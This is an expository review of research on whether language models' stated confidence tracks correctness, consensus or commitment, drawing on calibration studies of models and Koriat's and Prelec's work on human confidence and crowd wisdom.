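# Whether verbalized confidence in language models predicts correctness or agreement

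## What verbalized confidence is and what it might predict

A language model's verbalized confidence is the figure, such as "85%", or phrase, such as "highly likely", that it gives when a user asks how sure it is of an answer. Most readers and most research treat the figure as the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) gives the usual definition of confidence as an estimate of the probability that the chosen answer is correct, then argues that the number a language model states fits that definition badly.

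A model might instead state high confidence in answers that most other respondents would also give, or in answers that it will later stick to. On ordinary questions, these possibilities lead to nearly the same predictions, so finding out which is true takes some care.

### How researchers elicit it

The simplest method is to ask for the answer and the confidence together. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, used a prompt that begins "Read the question, provide your answer and your confidence in this answer." The prompt defines confidence as how likely the answer is to be true, and it limits the reply to the answer as a number, a comma, and a confidence level between 0 and 100. In their sample question, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the model has to give the total number of bolts. The model's whole reply was "3,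 85%". The answer, 3, is correct, and 85% is the verbalized confidence.

There are many ways to ask a model for its confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared asking for the answer and its probability in one reply with asking for the probability in a second round. They also tried asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and asking for a phrase from a fixed list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted these phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. Xiong and colleagues also had the model rate its earlier answer in a new chat session.

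The format in which a model states its confidence matters more than it should if the model is reporting one stable quantity. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested three formats on five small Qwen2.5 models: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two. They predicted that the formats would rank the answers similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60, but the three correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. This is partly a ceiling effect, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, leaving little variation to correlate with the other formats. But the models also passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. Under that scoring, answering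 raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a respondent who was really 90% sure would never pass. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

### Measures that do not rely on what the model says

Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token-probability confidence is a score computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long answers do not score low merely because they are long. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6. The score applies to the wording of an answer rather than to the claim it makes. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which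 is false even though each word follows naturally from the last. Many companies do not release token probabilities, but anyone who can ask a model a question can elicit verbalized confidence. Kumaran notes that it is the only confidence measure available for many widely used models.

Self-consistency requires no access to the model's internals either. The researcher asks one model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and scores each answer by the fraction of samples that give it. With five samples the score is coarse, since it can only be a multiple of 20%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) distinguishes this measure from cross-model consensus, for which several independently trained models each answer once and the score is the share of models that give the most common answer. The two scores can differ widely, because one model may give the same answer in all fifty samples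 while every other model gives a different one.

The names of measures in the literature are sometimes misleading. Tian and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with what they call the model's conditional probability. Because the companies did not provide token probabilities, the researchers estimated it from ten samples, so in effect they measured self-consistency.

### Origins in 2022

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, introduced the idea under the name "verbalized probability". One reason they gave for having models state their confidence was that a claim can be phrased in many ways, so each phrasing has a low token probability even when the claim is hardly in doubt. They further trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on arithmetic problems, each paired with the model's own answer and a confidence label. The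 label was the model's measured accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 got 30% of a certain kind of subtraction right, every answer of that kind was labeled 30%.

After training on addition and subtraction, GPT-3 stated probabilities that predicted correctness better than token probabilities or a constant guess on a different set of questions, each with several correct answers. The mean squared error between probability and outcome, on a percentage scale, was 22.0 for stated probabilities, 37.4 for token probabilities and 34.1 for the constant guess. On multiplication and division, stated probabilities did worse than token probabilities (15.5 against 10.4) and about as well as the constant guess. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence label in training because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. The labels reflected average correctness on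 a type of question, so a model can learn from them which questions are hard for it without learning which of its answers to a given question is right.

Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question again with its answer as a proposal, asked whether the proposal was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True", which they called P(True). This is a judgment about the model's own answer, but it comes from token probabilities, not from a number the model states. For a related task, predicting in advance whether the model could answer a question, they tried having it state a percentage, saw no major gains in early experiments, and used a trained classifier instead.

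In a variation that bears directly on agreement, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking for its verdict. For the third president of the United States, the list had Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model had to judge "James Monroe". Showing the list clearly improved the judgments on short-answer tasks. It may have helped by giving the model a rough count of how often it produces each answer, or simply by showing it rival answers, which is how Kadavath and colleagues describe the method. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

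### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against stated confidence, and often summarize the mismatch as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values. Tian and colleagues give the standard example of calibration without discrimination, a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always states 50% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the right answers.

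The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two right answers have confidence 90 and 70, and two wrong ones have 80 and 40. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Halving every confidence score would ruin good calibration without changing the AUROC.

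Ghosh and colleagues found that verbalized confidence, after a statistical adjustment, was better calibrated than self-consistency but had lower resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between low- and high-confidence answers. On the 842 questions for which they had every measure, verbalized confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for self-consistency. Its error was low because its values stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, which can produce good calibration without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Its resolution was 0.032, compared with 0.064 for self-consistency.

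The ranking of confidence measures can also depend on small methodological choices. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five models on four datasets fixed and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they measured token probabilities. Token-probability confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Verbalized confidence scored 0.70 in both cases, so it outperformed token probabilities only with the bare question.

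### What the number could follow

Researchers prompt the model for its confidence that an answer is correct. The model has no answer key, so its stated confidence can predict correctness only by reflecting something else that correlates with it.

Verbalized confidence may predict how often the model's other samples give the same answer. A model may state higher confidence in an answer it would give nine times in ten than in one it would give three times in ten. Frequent answers are often right, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists several reasons why a model might repeat a wrong one: a memorized shortcut, a misconception shared by all its samples, or a habit of choosing the option in a certain position.

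Verbalized confidence might also predict agreement with other models. A model states its confidence without seeing other models' answers, so any link to their agreement would have to be indirect. For instance, models learn from much the same text, so they could all make an error that is common in that text, each with high confidence. Pooling their answers would then do little to remove the error. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report that polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer on five benchmarks.

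Kumaran proposes that verbalized confidence predicts how ready a model is to stand by its answer. In his experiments, a model answers and states its confidence, and only afterwards learns that it must either give the answer to a user or withdraw it and say "I don't know". If the stated confidence predicts this decision better than it predicts correctness, it would be a report on the model's own future behavior. Kim and Kang's results point the same way. When they gave models candidate answers to rate, the stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to favor the models' own wrong answers.

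### Why only a wrong majority can separate them

If ten people were asked to name the largest planet in the solar system, eight might correctly say Jupiter and two might say Saturn. If the same people were asked to name the hottest planet, seven might say Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun, and three might correctly say Venus, which is hotter because its thick atmosphere traps heat. Mercury would then be a dominant misconception, a wrong answer that most respondents give.

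| Question | Answer | Respondents | Confidence if it follows correctness | Confidence if it follows agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest planet | Jupiter (right) | 8 | higher | higher |
| Largest planet | Saturn (wrong) | 2 | lower | lower |
| Hottest planet | Venus (right) | 3 | higher | lower |
| Hottest planet | Mercury (wrong) | 7 | lower | higher |

Both accounts predict that the eight will be more confident than the two on the Jupiter question, so it can't show which account is right. The accounts make opposite predictions on the Venus question. The three who say Venus should be more confident if confidence follows correctness, while the seven who say Mercury should be more confident if it follows agreement. The psychologist Asher Koriat made this comparison with people long before anyone made it with language models.

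Most test sets contain far more questions of the Jupiter kind than of the Venus kind, so confidence that tracks only agreement can still score well as a predictor of correctness. Suppose a test has nine questions with the Jupiter pattern and one with the Venus pattern, and each respondent's confidence equals the share of respondents who gave the same answer. This score contains no information about the truth beyond the answer's popularity, yet its AUROC is 0.99 over all the answers together and zero on the Venus question alone.

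Pooling answers from different questions misleads in another way. Suppose all ten respondents state 90 on the largest planet and 50 on the hottest, whatever they answered. The pooled AUROC over the two questions is 0.75, even though right and wrong answers to the same question have identical confidence. The stated confidence tracks difficulty, as the labels of Lin and colleagues did. The comparison therefore has to be between answers to the same question, which measures within-question discrimination.

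The test depends heavily on an accurate answer key. If the key marks a correct and popular answer as wrong, the question is miscounted as one where the majority is wrong, and confidence that tracks correctness will appear to track agreement. Ghosh and colleagues found errors of this kind when they had people check 200 automatically graded outputs. Five were misgraded, all of them correct mathematical answers that the grader had rejected over formatting. Questions where the majority is wrong also can't show how willing a model is to stand by its answer. A researcher has to measure that separately, by giving the model a chance to withdraw the answer.

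When answers are combined in a confidence-weighted vote, the result depends partly on which group is more confident. Xiong and colleagues calculate each answer's share by adding up the confidence stated for it and dividing by the total confidence stated for all answers. Suppose a plain vote on the hottest planet gives Mercury 70% and Venus the rest. If the Venus group states 90 and the Mercury group 60, Mercury's share falls to 61%, and it still wins. If the two confidence figures are swapped, Mercury's share rises to 78%.

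## What studies of people found about confidence and consensus

In 1975, the psychologist Asher Koriat showed people pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as "chou" and "mei", and asked which word meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They got 58.1% right, a little better than chance, and their accuracy rose from 54% at the lowest of four confidence ratings to 66% at the highest. They had no obvious way to tell good guesses from bad ones in languages they had never heard. Koriat (2008) recounts in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* that he came to suspect people were more confident in the guesses that most others also made, which in this task were usually right. So in 1976 he repeated the task with many pairs that most people get wrong, and found that people were more confident in the wrong answers on those pairs.

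### Questions that most people get wrong

In the 2008 experiment, Koriat tested general knowledge instead. He had 41 psychology students answer 105 two-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. He deliberately included many misleading questions. He then counted a question as having a clear majority if at least 28 of the 41 students had chosen the same answer. The majority was right on 35 questions and wrong on 13, and the other 57 had no clear majority.

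He measured discrimination with gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Like the AUROC, it compares each right answer with each wrong one, but it leaves out ties. On the questions that most students got right, gamma averaged 0.47, so when a student's right and wrong answers differed in confidence, the student was more confident in the right one about 74% of the time. On the questions that most got wrong, gamma was −0.24, and the student was more confident in the right answer only about 38% of the time. The students answered 22.9% of these questions correctly, with a mean confidence of 69.2%. On questions without a clear majority answer, gamma was close to zero. The more and less knowledgeable halves of the students showed the same reversal.

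These correlations compare one person's answers to different questions. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) later used the same data to compare people who had answered the same question differently. On 78 of 104 questions, those who gave the more popular answer were more confident on average than those who gave the less popular one.

Koriat's data suggest that confidence depends on correctness as well as consensus, although he concludes that it follows consensus rather than correctness. He matched the 13 questions on which the majority was wrong with 13 on which a majority of about the same size was right. If only consensus mattered, confidence in the majority answer should have exceeded confidence in the minority answer by the same amount in both sets. The difference was 15.8 percentage points where the majority was right and 4.8 where it was wrong. One possible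 reason is that some people know the answer and are sure of it, whatever others think.

Other researchers have found the same reversal. In a 2006 experiment that Koriat describes, Brewer and Sampaio tested people's memory for sentences, some written to prompt a particular mistake. On the misleading sentences, confidence averaged 5.8 out of 7 for wrong responses and 5.0 for right ones. On the other sentences, average confidence was higher for right responses. Koriat (2011) replicated the result with perceptual judgments, such as which of two irregular lines is longer.

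### A shared pool of considerations

Koriat's explanation is that a person choosing between two answers calls to mind a handful of considerations, such as facts, associations, images or hunches. Each favors one answer, and all count equally. The person chooses the answer that most of them favor, and is more confident when the majority is larger. Koriat calls this the self-consistency model. Self-consistency here means agreement among the considerations behind a single answer, whereas in work on language models it means agreement among repeated answers.

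Koriat's index of confidence is 1 − √(pq), where p is the share of considerations that favor one answer and q is the share that favor the other. With seven considerations, the index is 1 if all favor the same answer, 0.65 if they split six to one, and 0.51 if they split four to three.

The link to consensus comes from a further assumption that people with similar experience draw their considerations from the same pool. Suppose 70% of the considerations that come to mind about the capital of Australia favor Sydney, and each person draws seven at random. About 87% of people will choose Sydney, with an average of 5.2 of their seven considerations supporting that choice. The 13% who choose Canberra will have an average of only 4.3 supporting theirs, because samples that favor Canberra usually do so by a small margin. The people who choose Sydney will therefore be more confident on average, although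 Canberra is the capital. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. On this account, confidence usually predicts correctness because the shared pool usually favors the right answer.

If the model is right, confidence should also predict whether a person will give the same answer again. When the students in the 2008 experiment answered the questions a second time, they repeated 95% of the answers they had given with confidence above their own median and 74% of the rest. People were also more confident when they gave the more common response to statements with no right answer, such as "Every problem has a solution." Koriat (2024), in *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, argues more generally that confidence tracks how reliable a choice is and reflects accuracy only indirectly.

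The calibration results fit this less well. On 36 general-knowledge questions, mean confidence was 12.4 points above accuracy, but only 6.8 points above the share of other students who gave the same answer, and 12.8 points below the share of answers that students repeated in the second round. If confidence were an estimate of whether a student would give the same answer again, it should have been closest to the share of repeated answers. However, students may have repeated some answers because they remembered giving them, and the misleading questions lowered accuracy, so none of the three gaps is easy to interpret.

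No one has directly observed the pool of considerations either. When researchers asked people to list their reasons before choosing, they gave about three per question, but Koriat assumes a sample of around seven because many considerations are hard to put into words. He also grants that earlier theories of confidence could be adapted to make the same predictions. The evidence for a link between confidence and consensus is therefore much stronger than the evidence for Koriat's explanation of that link.

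### When the more confident member of a pair decides

If confidence follows consensus, letting the more confident of two people decide should help on most questions and hurt on those where the majority is wrong. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied pairs who discussed a difficult visual judgment, and found that pairs of similar ability did better together than their better member did alone. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had participants work alone instead. He then paired them by accuracy, put their confidence ratings on a common scale, and used the more confident member's answer to each question.

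| Task | Pairs | Questions | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the odd target | 19 | Randomly generated | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Which European country is larger | 30 | Randomly paired | 78.4% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Which line is longer | 19 | Most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Which line is longer | 19 | Most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
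| Which shape is larger | 20 | Most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Which shape is larger | 20 | Most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| General knowledge | 20 | Most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| General knowledge | 20 | Most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

Choosing the more confident answer in each pair was more accurate than relying on the pair's better member when most people were right, but less accurate when most were wrong. For lines and shapes together, accuracy on the majority-wrong questions fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. Koriat reports in the paper's supplement that the drop for general knowledge was smaller and could be due to chance. The general-knowledge figures are also a new analysis of the 2008 experiment, not a separate replication. Choosing the less confident answer worked better on the majority-wrong questions but was still wrong about two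 thirds of the time, because both members of a pair often made the same mistake.

Koriat also tried the method on pairs of answers from the same person. Fifty students judged the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and for each question he took the answer the student had been more confident in. On majority-right questions, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%, a smaller gain than with two people. A person's two answers had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.02 between the members of a pair, so the second answer added less information. On majority-wrong questions, the method made no reliable difference.

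These findings help a decision-maker only if they know which kind of question they face, and Koriat could sort his questions only because he had the answers. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported that Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel saw the open problem as whether any cue reveals in advance that a question will mislead the crowd.

### The surprisingly popular rule

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each respondent which answer is right and what percentage of respondents will choose each answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then picks the answer whose actual share of the vote is higher than its average predicted share.

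Their main example is the question "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, yes or no?" The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Suppose 80% vote yes and predict that 95% will vote yes. The other 20% vote no and predict that 80% will vote yes, since they know that the mistake is common. The average prediction for yes is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%.

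Yes gets 80% of the vote, less than the average prediction of 92%. No gets 20%, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule picks no, which is correct. The result depends heavily on how much agreement the majority expects. If the yes voters had predicted 75% for yes instead of 95%, the average prediction would have been 76%, and the rule would have picked yes.

The rule should work because the right answer gets more votes than it would if it were wrong, and people who are unsure predict a vote somewhere in between. The right answer therefore gets more votes than people predict. For example, perhaps 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. Respondents who know these percentages, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is 60%, which is below the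 average prediction.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule always picks the best answer given the available evidence, but only for an infinite number of ideal respondents. These respondents must start from the same background knowledge, and each must receive a separate piece of evidence. They must also know how the evidence would be distributed in each possible world, and use it correctly in both their answers and their predictions. The rule still works under some departures from these conditions, such as when people predict the vote only for the world they think more likely. But if the evidence is misleading, the best answer given that evidence may be wrong.

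They also prove that no method that uses only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with ideal respondents. Their proof constructs two questions with the same votes and confidence but different right answers. The average predictions in this table follow from their numbers.

| | Philadelphia question | Columbia question |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
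| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The votes and confidence figures are identical in the two columns, so any rule that uses only those figures must give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains that confidence doesn't reflect whether people's information is common knowledge or known to few others.

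### How well the rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of students answered questions about the 50 state capitals, and 39 online workers answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and groups of students and art professionals estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

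"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" tested the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that more people give than people predicted. On the items with confidence ratings, the method made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than picking the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. The paper reports 290 items with confidence ratings, but the three studies it lists as measuring confidence add up to 210.

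The art prices show how a vote can exaggerate a shared belief. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but their majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Each reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and in the vote that assumption was counted once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% voted for it.

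The questions favored the rule. When the majority is right, the rule can at best match it, so the gain depends on how often the majority is wrong. Each question about capitals named the state's largest city, which is usually not its capital. The researchers chose trivia questions so that most people in earlier pilots had been wrong on about half of them. Even so, the rule cut errors on the trivia by only 14%, compared with 48% on the capitals. Many of the trivia respondents predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions gave little information about when the majority was wrong.

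The "surprisingly popular" rule has done less well on future events. In a study of American football by Lee and colleagues, it beat a confidence-weighted vote among self-described experts but lost to a simple majority. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) followed with three preregistered studies. When students predicted 216 football games, the rule was right on 51.4%, the majority on 53.9% and the confidence-weighted vote on 55.6%. Among students who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz, the rule was the most accurate, but by only one game.

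The rule got 88 of 110 races in the 2018 US elections right, compared with 87 for the majority. Its score rose to 91 with only people who did well on a politics quiz, but fell to 79 with only people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. In the third study, a group of mostly basketball fans predicted 465 games, and the rule got 313 right, compared with 306.5 for the majority, with ties counting as half. These leads are small, and Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule helps only when respondents know the subject. That fits the theory, since the rule can bring out a minority's knowledge only if some minority has it, and there may be no one who knows the result of a game not yet played.

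### What the human results suggest about language models

Koriat's results suggest that a study of language models would need many questions where the most common answer is wrong. In the matched comparison, people were only 4.8 points more confident in the popular wrong answer than in the unpopular right one, a difference too small to detect with a handful of questions.

Koriat's explanation might also apply to models, whose common training text could serve as the shared pool. But this is an analogy that his data can't confirm, and finding the same pattern in models wouldn't show that the same process had produced it. A model produces its confidence figure as text, after training that may have shaped such figures directly, and Ghosh, Kumar and Garg found that the format of the question can change the figure a great deal.

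Prelec and colleagues' survey of 33 people at MIT gives another reason to distinguish confidence from expected agreement. Respondents who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who knew it wasn't expected most people to disagree, yet the two groups were about equally confident. A language model's verbalized confidence might likewise match the agreement among other models without being a forecast of it. Researchers who want a forecast have to ask for a predicted vote share, and results from people can't establish whether a model's predictions about other respondents would be accurate.

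## Reliability diagrams for verbalized confidence

To build a reliability diagram, a researcher asks a model a set of questions, records its answer and confidence for each, and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If confidence matches accuracy, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

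### One set of confidence figures, two targets

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its answers fall into three confidence bins. A researcher marks each answer against the key and records its agreement, the share of other models that gave the same answer.

| Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Mean agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
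| 30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For accuracy it is

0.60 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.245.

For agreement, the same calculation gives

0.60 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.029.

So the same confidence figures predict agreement well but correctness poorly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues made this comparison with real models.

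The diagram doesn't show that the model's confidence follows agreement on individual answers, because each point is an average. In the top bin, 54 answers might have agreement of 1.0 and the other six only 0.3, and the bin would still average 0.93. The model would then have stated about 95% confidence for six answers that most other models rejected.

The small error for agreement also depends mostly on the overall level of the figures. Subtracting 0.25 from every confidence in the example lowers the error for accuracy to 0.005, well below the 0.029 for agreement, without changing the ranking of the answers. The original comparison shows mainly that average confidence and agreement were high and average accuracy was not. A model that stated 0.87 for every answer would have zero error for agreement, although its confidence would carry no information about which answers other models share.

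Finally, the diagram pools answers to different questions. In the example, accuracy and agreement both fall as confidence falls, which would also happen if confidence tracked only how difficult each question was.

### The Brier score

The Brier score evaluates stated confidence without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. An answer with 0.95 confidence has a squared difference of 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. If every answer in the example has the mean confidence of its bin, the Brier score is 0.283. The model would have scored better by stating 0.50 every time, which always gives 0.25.

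The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is lowest when the model states exactly 0.70. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can bring ECE to zero by stating its overall accuracy for every answer. The Brier score penalizes this failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it also depends on how many questions the model gets right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

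### Findings from 2023

In Xiong and colleagues' diagrams for grade-school math problems, most answers fall at the right-hand edge. The models mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy was far lower. Averaged over eight datasets, ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4's stated confidence was weak at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.63. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating people, who also favor high, round numbers when they express confidence.

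Their results also show that calibration can improve even when confidence gets no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When they had GPT-3.5 reason step by step on the math problems, its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. The model solved more problems, so its accuracy rose toward the high confidence it was already stating. With the same prompt, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence on every one. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

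Tian and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion, partly because they compared verbalized confidence with self-consistency over ten samples. These are their ECE figures for GPT-4:

| Questions | Share of ten samples | Verbalized, one guess | Verbalized, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

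Verbalized confidence had the lower error on all three datasets, and asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped a lot on two of them. However, for Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, verbalized confidence did worse than the sampling measure on the science questions (0.265 against 0.216).

Much of GPT-4's calibration error came from the overall level of its confidence. Tian and colleagues adjusted its stated confidences with temperature scaling, which fits a single number to make them all more or less extreme. This reduced the calibration error on the science questions from 0.201 to 0.084 when the model gave one guess per question.

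Calibration was worst on TruthfulQA, whose questions probe false beliefs that many people hold. Confidence that followed agreement would be poorly calibrated on such questions, because it would be high for popular errors. But confidence that stayed high regardless of the question would also be poorly calibrated, and Xiong and colleagues had often found this pattern.

### Results for recent models

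ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test, *Confidence Bench*, in which they asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions fall into four groups of 50. The first group concerns physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The second consists of calculations, and the third asks for a particular word in a well-known book. The fourth contains "unknowable" questions, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

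Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
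| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.1 got two thirds of the questions right but still scored slightly worse than the honest guesser, because it was too confident in its wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly new model, stated a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80% for nearly every answer. If it had stated its overall accuracy, 55%, for every answer, it would have scored 0.247 instead of 0.367.

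ECE and Brier score also rank the respondents differently. The human had the lowest ECE, and GPT-5's was slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.6's, but Claude had a better Brier score than either. The human figures are only a rough point of reference because they come from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

On the unknowable questions, the best models tended to state 25% confidence, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that these models were right far more than 25% of the time. This may be because the right option was easier to guess than the question writers intended.

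Newer models have done well on a different kind of task, labeling texts for properties such as stance, humor and politeness. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The best-calibrated model had a median ECE of 0.066 over 15 tasks. Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability for each label without writing any text, had a median of 0.157. Three Claude models were better calibrated than Jev, and the other 16 language models were worse.

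A median can hide a task on which a model fails completely. All 19 language models scored below the random baseline at labeling empathy in conversations between peers. In this study, "correct" means that a label matches the one human annotators settled on, often after disagreeing. For tasks like these, correctness is itself a kind of human agreement, so good calibration can't show that a model's confidence tracks the truth rather than what people would say.

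Calibration on harder reasoning tasks varies widely between models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures it on filling gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, calibration error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, while some other models were usually 70 to 90 percentage points off. The paper suggests that the best three were trained in some way that tied confidence to correctness, but this is a guess from their results.

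### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have long known that people are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

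That average combines overconfidence on some tests with underconfidence on others. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time but stated an average confidence of 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, it was right 93% of the time but stated an average of 79%. The direction of the error depends on how hard the test is for the particular model. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on the same logic puzzles, getting 97% right with an average stated confidence of 82%.

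Tests like these differ in much more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability that the guess falls in that range, so the stated probability can be compared with a true one, rather than only with a right or wrong mark as in an ordinary test.

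The models' stated confidence rose with the actual probability, but by too little. For the narrowest range, they stated 34.2% on average, and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the widest, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

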